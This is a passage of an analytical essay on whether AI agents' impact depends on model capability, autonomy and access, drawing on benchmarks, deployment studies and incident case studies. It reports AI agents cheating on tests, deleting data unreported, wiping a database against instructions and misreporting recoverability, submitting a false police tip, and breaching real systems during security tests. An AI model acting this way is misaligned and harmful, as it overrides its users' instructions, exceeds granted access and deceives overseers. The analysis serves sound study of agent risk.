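|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain. But error could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

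Disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice, is therefore a further variable. In the impact formula it is part of the probability of each outcome, which depends on whether the model tries as well as whether it can succeed. Disposition differs from capability. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Sol on the humanoid test, yet it cheated nearly four times as often. Disposition also has more than one dimension. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than OpenAI's, but Faisal reports that the Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting instructions an attacker had hidden in the material they were reading.

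When the brokerage replaces its model in the grid, skill and disposition change together, so a rise in unauthorised trades would not show which caused it. A researcher could separate them by adding a condition in which every model is instructed to make the unauthorised trade. The results in that condition would mostly reflect skill and access.

### Permissions, the missing columns

Dang, a security researcher at Cogent, describes a test close to this condition in *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*. Dang told five frontier models to cheat. One fixed rule, which the software applied whenever an agent called a tool, cut successful cheats by roughly 79%. Limiting access can evidently prevent a great deal of harm even when the model is trying to cause it.

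The test has two levels of permission, with the rule and without it, and the 79% figure pools all five models. From that figure, we can't tell whether the rule cut every model's successes by about the same amount or stopped the weaker models completely and the strongest one hardly at all, as the objector would expect.

Most benchmarks also score whether the agent completed the task, not the consequences of its actions. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. A benchmark that checked only the free space would have recorded a success. The humanoid test comes slightly closer to measuring consequences, because the model fails the coffee task if it spills more than 5% of the water. But the test is pass/fail, so all spills above that limit count the same.

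In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants considered an AI that hacks bank accounts to make money. They rated its causal contribution at 62 out of 100 when the user had ordered the hacking and at 80 when the AI had chosen the method itself, although it broke into bank accounts in both versions. People asked to rate efficacy would probably also rate a more autonomous agent higher for the same consequences, so a researcher would do better to count dollars or deleted files.

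The full grid would be affordable. Five models, four levels of access, 25 scenarios and five repeats make 2,500 runs. Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on their runs, or $1.84 each, and at that rate the grid would cost roughly $4,600. With 125 runs in each cell, however, the margin of error on an interaction between success rates is about 18 percentage points if the runs are independent and the rates are near one half. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 31,000 runs, roughly as many as Hardy and colleagues analysed, and cost about $57,000. Building the simulated accounts, customer records and machines in which an agent could do measurable damage would cost extra.

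## What deployed agents show

No experiment has tested every combination of autonomy, generality and model capability, but researchers have recorded some of the models, tools and levels of supervision that firms and users choose for their agents. These records can't replace an experiment, because any pattern in them may come from people's reasons for choosing as they did. But the objector claims that capability, access and autonomy rise together in actual use, and an experiment with assigned conditions can't test that.

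This section draws on four studies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and tool use by its customers' agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty products. Stein classified tools that developers publish for agents to use. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed people who build agents.

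| Study | What it counts | Model | Autonomy | Access | Stakes or effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool calls and Claude Code turns | Claude only | Claude's score from 1 to 10, and length of turns | Whether safeguards seem to exist | Possible harm, on Claude's score from 1 to 10 |
| Staufer and colleagues | Products | Model family | L1 to L5, from public documents | Tools, from public documents | None |
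| Stein | Published tools | None | For payment tools only | Whether a tool reads, reasons or acts | Importance of the occupation a tool serves |
| Pan and colleagues | Deployed systems | Named by some teams | Steps before a person intervenes | Described in interviews | None |

None of the four combines a test of the model's skill with a count of what the agent changed, so none can directly measure how capability relates to efficacy. They provide more evidence on how autonomy relates to the other properties.

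### A million tool calls

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. A tool call is one request from a model to a tool, such as an instruction to read a file or send a message. Claude scored each call for risk, from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). It also scored each call for autonomy, with low scores for agents that seemed to follow explicit instructions and high scores for agents that seemed to operate independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. It lists ten clusters as examples of high risk or high autonomy:

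| What the agents did | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Built backdoors to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Moved sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Responded to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Deployed fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Tested security by stealing credentials, in disguise | 8.3 | 3.3 |
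| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watched email and alerted operators to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Ran routine checks on the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |

The agents that ran health checks worked with almost no direction, and a mistake would have done little harm. The agents that moved chemicals followed instructions closely, although a mistake could have hurt someone. An agent can therefore have more autonomy than another and pose less risk. When Anthropic plotted all its clusters, only a few were high in both autonomy and risk. Of the clusters it listed, only the theft of API keys clearly belongs in that group, and Anthropic believes that many such clusters are security tests.

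Across the ten listed clusters, autonomy and risk correlate at −0.47, and at −0.86 without the stolen-keys cluster. Anthropic listed these clusters because they scored high on at least one of the two scales, and that alone produces a negative correlation, so the figures don't show that people supervise risky agents more closely. Similarly, if someone tosses two fair coins many times and discards every result with two tails, the coins correlate at −0.5 in the remaining results, although neither affects the other. This happens because a tail on one coin now guarantees a head on the other.

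The full set of clusters would avoid this problem, but Anthropic published no correlation for it. Anthropic reports that most clusters have low risk scores, while autonomy varies widely. It left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so the sample doesn't show rare combinations. Long workflows contribute more calls than short ones, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of all calls.

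### Why a risk score is only a proxy for efficacy

Efficacy is how much an agent can change, while risk is the harm that might follow if an action goes wrong. An agent that only retrieves medical records changes nothing, so it might score 0 for efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix. Its risk score is 4.4 because a leak would be serious. An agent that trades cryptocurrency moves money, but its risk score is 2.2. Ranking efficacy by risk score would put the medical records agent above the trading agent.

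Claude also scored only what it could see around each call, not what happened afterwards. Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades were real, or whether a person reviewed an agent's output before anyone used it. A simulated trade can look identical to a real one in the text of a call, but the difference between simulated and real environments is central to efficacy.

Another problem is that Claude scored both autonomy and risk. It may tend to rate a reckless-looking call high on both, as the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty partly reflected one general impression. Anthropic warns that the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single action. It checked some classifications against internal data, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the customers' calls by hand.

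Anthropic's estimate of how many actions are irreversible comes closer to measuring efficacy. Claude judged that 0.8% of the calls in the sample, about 8,000, could not be undone. But this doesn't measure the size of an action's effect either, since an email to one customer can't be undone but usually has little effect.

Claude judged human oversight less reliably. It found that 80% of calls had some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. When Anthropic checked these judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The true share is therefore probably below 73%.

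### Whether better models explain the rise in autonomy

According to the objection from capability, deployers give better models more freedom, so autonomy should rise as models improve. Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

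Turn lengths rose smoothly across releases of new models. Anthropic argues that they would have jumped at each release if autonomy depended purely on capability. It suggests that growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

This argument defeats only the simplest version of the objection. Users may adopt a new model gradually and need weeks to learn what they can safely leave to it, so a sudden gain in capability could produce a smooth rise in autonomy. The published curve is also a seven-day average, which blurs any jump. A rise from 25 to 45 minutes in a little over three months implies a doubling time of about four months. METR's time horizons double about as fast, every 3.6 months, as the objector would expect if people delegated longer tasks as soon as models could do them.

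The data since mid-January fit the objection less well, because the longest turns became somewhat shorter although the models had not become worse. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions changed as new users joined and others returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same unsupervised task sooner.

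Differences between users of the same product are better evidence that capability isn't the only cause of autonomy. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can give it more autonomy by turning this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched approval off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Even this comparison doesn't hold the model completely fixed. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions probably did so months later, perhaps with a newer model. People who use a tool that much may also have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 to see whether people without coding experience can direct the agent through complex technical work.

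Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. But they checked fewer actions in advance, so an auditor who counted only approvals would conclude that experienced users' agents had far more autonomy, when interruptions alone would suggest they had less.

Claude Code's capability and autonomy did rise together when Anthropic's own staff used it. Between August and December, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This supports the objector, although Claude again judged which tasks succeeded, and the staff may have become better at using the tool.

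### Harder tasks and fewer humans

Autonomy and task complexity are correlated in Anthropic's data. On its public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones.

Capability could cause this correlation indirectly. A weak model can't write a compiler, so people who want one will use a strong model, and they can't easily approve each of its thousands of steps. But Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by model, so readers can't check whether stronger models had less supervision on tasks of equal difficulty. Anthropic suggests that approving each step is less practical when there are many, and that experienced users may set more of the complex tasks.

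Part of the correlation may also come from the scoring, because Claude judged both the complexity of each call and the human involvement in it. One of Anthropic's examples of a complex task, "autonomously finding zero-day exploits" (unknown security flaws), includes autonomy in its description. If Claude tended to rate a task as complex because nobody was supervising it, the two measures would overlap.

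Claude Code also stopped on its own more often when tasks were more complex. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine an agent's autonomy.

### Strong models with little freedom

The practitioner survey by Pan and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that a good model need not be given much autonomy. It received 306 responses, of which 86 concerned systems in production or a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a human intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. With so few answers, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample.

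Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, whose agents don't seem to have had weak models. Seventeen teams used closed-source models, and ten named models from Anthropic or OpenAI that were then among the best available. Sixteen teams still had the agent follow a workflow that people had laid out in advance. An AI agent for insurance, for example, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and can make its own choices only within each step.

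The main reason was reliability. A better model didn't automatically make a better agent. Some teams found that a newer model broke prompts and tests they had written for an older one, so they kept both models running.

An objector could still argue that capability governs autonomy, because teams restrict agents they can't rely on and will relax the restrictions as models improve. The survey data can't settle this, because Pan and colleagues asked each team only once. The data is also getting old. Collection ended in November 2025, and at METR's rate of growth, time horizons have become about ten times as long since then. The sample isn't representative, because they recruited mainly through their own networks and events for agent developers.

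Anthropic infers from its own data that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". It contrasts METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code's longest turns, which last 42 minutes. But the five hours refer to how long the tasks take people and the 42 minutes to how long the agent works, so their difference doesn't measure the gap.

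### One model family, many deployments

The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, the latest available, describes thirty products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second researcher checked each entry, but they didn't test the agents. Nearly all the products use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, but they differ greatly in autonomy and in what they can do.

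| Type of product | Number | Typical autonomy | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3, higher for some | Search, run code, edit files |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | Click, type and navigate on web pages |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | L1 to L2 while someone designs the agent, L3 to L5 once it runs | Update customer and business records |

Autonomy can vary within one product. Staufer and colleagues rate ordinary chat at L1 and "deep research" at L3 to L5. Developers and users must be setting much of an agent's autonomy, since the model family often stays the same. But models in the same family can differ greatly in capability.

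HubSpot Breeze and ChatGPT Agent both use OpenAI's models, but Breeze agents can run with more autonomy and have a narrower reach. Businesses use Breeze to build agents for sales and customer service. A person designs a Breeze agent at L1 to L3, but the finished agent can run at L5 when an event such as a database change triggers it. It acts mainly on internal databases and the organisation's own tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox. ChatGPT Agent can act on websites across the internet, but it ranges from L2 to L4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying.

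Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is high on both. It works at autonomy levels L4 to L5 on the open web. ChatGPT Agent has an approval step for sensitive operations, but Staufer and colleagues found none in Comet.

Breeze shows that a deployer can combine high autonomy with limited reach, but not how common the combination is or how much harm such an agent could do inside the company. Breeze requires approval by default, and the Index doesn't record how many customers switch this off. An internal database can also matter a great deal, and because HubSpot lists compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, some of the records may be medical.

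Six teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues let their agents read information but not change anything. One of these agents investigates failures in computer systems, writes bug reports and proposes a plan, and engineers then decide what to do. Its model may be excellent, but it has an effect only through the people who read its reports. Another team lets its agent freely adapt code to a new version of Spark, a data-processing system, but only in a sandbox, and the code must go through automated tests before it leaves. This is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend, which is to allow full autonomy only when efficacy is contained.

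One team gave its agent the same permissions as its user but reported that the agent could get around them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. An auditor who read only the list of permissions would underestimate what that agent could reach.

### Why the Index can't show how the axes correlate

Correlations between autonomy and generality or access among the Index's products would be misleading, because a product had to meet a minimum on all four of the Index's properties to be included. It needed at least intermediate autonomy (L2), the ability to make at least three tool calls without help, write access with a choice of tools, and the versatility to handle new tasks. Of 95 candidates, 30 met these and the other criteria.

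Statisticians call this problem *range restriction*. Height helps a great deal in basketball, but in a survey of professional players it would seem to help much less than it does, because nearly all of them are tall. If the relation between two properties is linear and the scatter around it is constant, the correlation after selection on one of them is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation among all agents and u is the spread (standard deviation) of the selected property among the admitted agents, divided by its spread among all agents. Suppose autonomy and generality correlate at 0.6 across all agents, autonomy follows a normal distribution, and an index admits only the most autonomous tenth. Then u is about 0.41 and the correlation inside the index falls to 0.29. Nobody can run this correction backwards for the real Index, because nobody knows how widely autonomy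 varies across all agents.

The problem is worse for access. If the regulator in the invented survey of a hundred agents had included only those with write access, as the Index does, every agent left would have the same access. Phi could not be calculated, even though it was 0.6 across the original hundred.

If two properties are unrelated among all agents, they stay unrelated among agents that pass a threshold on each, though generally not among agents that pass at least one. If the properties rise together, their correlation is usually weaker among agents that pass both thresholds. The Index requires high levels on every property, so a weak correlation among its agents would be poor evidence that the properties are independent.

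The Index also required a product to have a prominent developer, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or high public interest, so small firms with cheap models are unlikely to appear. Products also had to be general-purpose, which excludes narrow systems with large effects, such as the dam controller that changed the correlations among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles.

Even without selection, the scores would be hard to use. Claude Code's autonomy runs from L1 to L4, so a researcher would have to decide whether to enter 1, 4 or something between. Developers report capability benchmark results for only nine products. According to the AI Agent Index website, they disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the thirteen agents with the highest autonomy.

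### Tools that act in more places

Stein measured access on a much larger scale, collecting 177,436 tools from 19,388 public Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each tool as one for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something, such as editing a file or sending an email). It also classified each server as narrow-purpose, such as one that connects to a single company's service, or general-purpose, such as one that controls a web browser.

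Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. Tools that can control a browser or a whole computer drove most of this growth. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Over the whole period, action tools made up 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads, so users evidently wanted agents that could change things more than the supply of tools would suggest.

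Two shares that rise over the same months need not be related, but Stein also reports that 94% of general-purpose downloads involved action. If that figure applies to the whole period, we can reconstruct how the downloads were divided:

| Share of downloads | Action | Perception or reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 42.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Narrow-purpose | 22.1% | 32.5% | 54.6% |
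| Total | 64.8% | 35.2% | 100% |

The breadth of a tool's environment and its power to change things are correlated in this table, with a phi coefficient of 0.56. But all four combinations exist, including narrow tools that can act, such as one that sends cryptocurrency, and general tools that only read, such as one that searches the internet.

This result is limited evidence about agents because Stein measures the generality of tools, not of the agents that use them. A weak model with a browser has a general-purpose tool and may still fail at nearly everything on the web. Stein doesn't record which model used a tool, so the figures show two aspects of access growing together but don't measure model capability.

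The labels also vary in quality. Human validators agreed with Claude on 81% of tools when sorting them into perception, reasoning and action, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. For generality, agreement was 72% and kappa was 0.3, not far above chance. If the mistakes were random, the true association would be stronger than 0.56, but it would be weaker if Claude tended to label a server general because its tools could act.

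Downloads are a rough measure of use because an agent that installs a tool and never calls it counts as much as one that calls it a thousand times. They also miss cached copies and tools that run on remote servers. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers and assumed that each installation used every tool on the server once, so a server with thirty tools counts thirty times as much as a one-tool server with the same number of downloads. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

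An action tool can also have very low stakes. Stein estimated stakes by matching tools to occupations and using an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was an exception, and the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But high-stakes occupations include low-stakes tasks. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not prescribe drugs. The growth in action tools therefore does not measure the growth in efficacy.

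One of Stein's findings supports the objection. The share of new servers with signs of help from AI coding agents rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. More capable coding models thus make tools easier to build, which widens other agents' access without any agent having to seize it. The people who publish and install the tools still decide which agents get them.

### The combination these studies would miss

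These studies mainly provide evidence about autonomy, and they show that high or low autonomy can occur with high or low reach. Comet is high on both, the sandboxed coding agent has high autonomy but little reach, and ChatGPT Agent at its L2 setting has wide reach but less autonomy. A read-only agent that follows a fixed workflow is low on both.

Users of Claude Code and Breeze can change the approval setting without changing the model or the tools, which is good evidence that autonomy can be adjusted separately. No study measured an agent's effects before and after such a change, so these cases don't show whether efficacy stays the same and can't be used to test for interaction.

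Statistical independence is a property of a whole population, and the four samples represent different populations. Stein's data are inconsistent with independence for two features of tools. Anthropic could test independence for autonomy and risk by publishing the correlation across all its clusters. It could also break down irreversible actions by model, since it sells models of different capability, although customers' choice of model for each task could still affect the comparison.

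It remains open whether capability and efficacy can even be combined freely. The read-only agents have strong models and little direct effect. The objector doubts the opposite pairing, a weak model with large effects, and these samples would probably miss it even if it were common. Anthropic studied its own models, nearly all the products in the Index use models from three leading families, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose the best models they could get. Accident reports are more likely than surveys of successful products to include a weak system with large effects.

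## Cases where capability and impact came apart

A weak system can have large effects, and one well-documented case predates agents built on language models. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a single-purpose automated program at the American brokerage Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost over $460 million.

The table below sorts that case and five others by the system's capability and by its direct access to anything outside its own computer.

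| | Little direct access | Wide direct access |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | No reported incident | Knight Capital's order router (2012); Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip (2026) |
| High capability | Claude's proofs about lattice cryptography (2026); the weaknesses that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found in current cryptography (2026) | Replit's coding agent (2025); Claude Mythos 5 in a British security test (2026) |

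The cell with no incidents probably contains the most systems. A spelling checker, for example, is weak and can affect very little, so people don't write incident reports about it.

### A one-purpose program connected to the stock market

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events at Knight in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The program, SMARS, was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It handled about 1% or more of all trading in shares listed in the United States.

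Knight had written new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and it never retested the function. In late July 2012 Knight's staff installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

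When flagged orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg started. Because it had no working counter, it kept sending small orders after the customer's order was full. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

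Access explains the size of the loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop an order. The positions reached $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. A $2 million position that fell by the same proportion would have lost about $138,000.

Autonomy explains the speed, because nobody approved individual orders. But people had several chances to intervene. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error before the market opened, and senior staff watched the positions grow after it opened. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router. While trying to fix the problem, staff made the damage worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

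The router could only route orders, so generality contributed nothing to its impact. The effect of its competence is easier to see than in most incidents, because the eight servers amount to a crude experiment in which all had the same access to the same market on the same morning and only their software differed. Seven servers traded what customers had asked for, and the eighth traded far more. Impact therefore depended on the quality of the software, as the critic says, but the worse software had the larger impact. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which accidental impact falls as reliability rises.

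The router fits Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent because it received orders and acted on a market, but it contained no trained model, which limits its value as an example of an AI agent. The case is also weaker evidence if efficacy excludes accidents, because nobody could have used Power Peg to bring about a chosen outcome.

American regulators already required brokers with market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset firm-wide limits. That rule has been in force since 2011 and applies however good a broker's software is. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

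### A small model on the open web

A case closer to today's agents involved Claude Haiku 4.5. In July 2026 Anthropic had the model invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police page that asked the public for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and no homicide detective had received it.

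Haiku is low in capability only compared with larger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes it as one of the company's small, fast models but particularly effective at coding and computer use. Haiku is therefore weaker evidence than Knight's router that a system of low capability can have wide access.

According to ABC News, Anthropic had instructed the model not to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. These instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and they could only influence what the model tended to do, not remove any of the actions available to it. Software that blocked every submission would have stopped any model, good or bad. The model could write to the police because nobody had prevented it. The pages were random, so nobody had decided that it should have that ability.

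Generality mattered here, unlike in the Knight case. A program built to fill in one company's order form could not have written a plausible tip on a page it had never seen. Also, no one reviewed what the model submitted. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

The tip had little effect because the police site's filter sent it to spam, and officials did not explain why. A more capable model might have written a tip that reached a detective, or it might have recognised that it should not submit anything. The case provides no evidence either way, but it shows that an agent with wide access can have little effect, even when the stakes are high, because the recipient has defences.

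Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from the company's testing and daily work, all with minimal real-world impact. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw or got around a restriction on data. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit that description well, because the model faced no obstacle.

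### Capable agents with wide access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes, and it then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent also told him that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to restore it.

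The agent's skill mattered mainly because it gave Lemkin a reason to use the agent. A poor coding agent would not have got the project as far as a live database, so the case supports the argument that people give competent agents more access. Deleting the database took no particular skill. Lemkin's instruction to stop was a limit on the agent's autonomy, but no software enforced it. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and offer a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both measures restrict what the agent can do without changing its model.

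Capability mattered far more in a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the test ran without the security safeguards of Anthropic's generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

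Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents, in which Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

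These incidents are better evidence for the critic than any survey of deployed products. Haiku also had an internet connection, and used it to send a form that any visitor could have sent. The models in the security tests used theirs to get into systems whose owners had never granted them access. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, those systems were among the models' reachable capabilities, although no list of the models' tools would have included them. Such a list would have understated the agents' reach, and the more skilled the model, the larger the error would have been.

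Even so, the models could not have reached anything outside the test without the open internet connection. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models, so it has treated access as only part of the problem.

### Proofs that nobody has to act on

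A mathematical proof can require great capability yet have no direct effect. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of theorems that an internal Claude model had proved about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than expected. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

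To produce such a proof, a model needs somewhere to calculate and a checker that accepts or rejects what it writes. More autonomy would hardly change the risk, because a model that works on a theorem unattended for a week has no more access to the outside world than one supervised by a mathematician who reads every line. Generality also matters little, because the checker would reject bad work in any branch of mathematics and could do nothing else.

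The papers can still influence their readers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the main result does not break the US lattice-based encryption standards, though the group expects the attack to improve. Computer checking also speeds up this influence, because readers can rely on a proof without first deciding whether to trust the model that wrote it.

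### Weaknesses in the cryptography that people use now

Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, working separately, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on today. Both made the discovery during tests of models they had not released. These weaknesses have nothing to do with the lattice papers, and the companies see no immediate danger to the public. The companies had already told the US government, which urged a faster move to newer standards that do not have these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to make the move in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

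Although no agent attacked a bank and the companies did not publish a method that anyone else could use, governments changed their advice and two large companies changed their plans. It is unclear whether the efficacy belonged to the models or to the people who learned of the findings.

This would fall in the mediated column of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, where substantial and lasting impact counts as level 3. On that reading, a model with no connection to any bank or government could have the same efficacy level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its tools.

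The case against that rating is that the models controlled very little. If astronomers see an asteroid heading for the Earth and governments respond, nobody credits the telescope with influence over them. Here the researchers chose to report the weaknesses, the companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and the officials decided to issue a warning. The models revealed flaws that had always existed and did not change the cryptography.

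However, the telescope comparison overstates people's control over the models' effects. When the brokerage's client rejects a recommended trade, nothing happens. The companies could withhold their methods, but they could not sensibly ignore the weaknesses they had learned about, since other researchers might find them too. Every effect still depended on people, who could shape the response but had much less freedom than the client to do nothing.

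This seems best described as impact through people, which counts as efficacy only if the definition includes indirect effects. A score based only on the models' access would be close to zero, which would accurately reflect what they could do directly but badly understate how much their work mattered.

The case also weakens one of the defender's best arguments, that a cap on the brokerage's trades limits every model. No comparable cap applies to a discovery, because its stakes depend on how people act on it. A weaker model in the same tests, with the same lack of access, would have found nothing, and officials would have had nothing to announce. The lattice papers suggest that impact also depends on whether a result breaks a standard in use. Their proofs also came from an advanced model with little direct access, but they broke no such standard, so the consequences were smaller.

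Some of the reaction to the encryption flaws has little to do with the models that found them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin was trading at about $43,300 when the companies published their statement. It rose to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures, so traders were mostly guessing. The price movement was therefore an effect of the vague press release and should not be counted as the models' impact.

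Capability was clearly important, but the companies have not disclosed how much researchers directed the models or what else the models can do, so the contributions of autonomy and generality are unknown.

### How often these combinations occur

These cases are enough to show that capability and impact can vary independently, but they are much weaker evidence of how common each combination is, because some incidents are more likely to become public than others. Suppose that in one year agents cause 100 losses of $1,000 and two losses of $10 million. If one in a hundred small losses becomes public and every large one does, the public record contains one small loss and two large ones. A reader of that record would conclude that large losses are twice as common as small ones, when small losses are actually fifty times as common.

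For example, in October 2011, after a weekend test, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices when the market opened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC order mentions this in a single paragraph, as a warning that Knight had missed. The SEC might not have issued the order if Knight hadn't lost far more ten months later.

Whether a case is published depends on someone finding and reporting it, as well as on the size of the loss. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that a model had written it, and they learned this only because Anthropic searched its logs and told them. A small firm whose cheap agent misfiles invoices may never check for errors, and has little reason to publish any it finds. Published cases therefore probably over-represent large losses and the few AI companies that search their logs,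 whose models tend to be among the most capable.

Incident reports also exaggerate the role of access. An agent that can't change anything can't directly cause an accident, so every direct accident on record involves an agent with access. That would be true however much capability affected harm.

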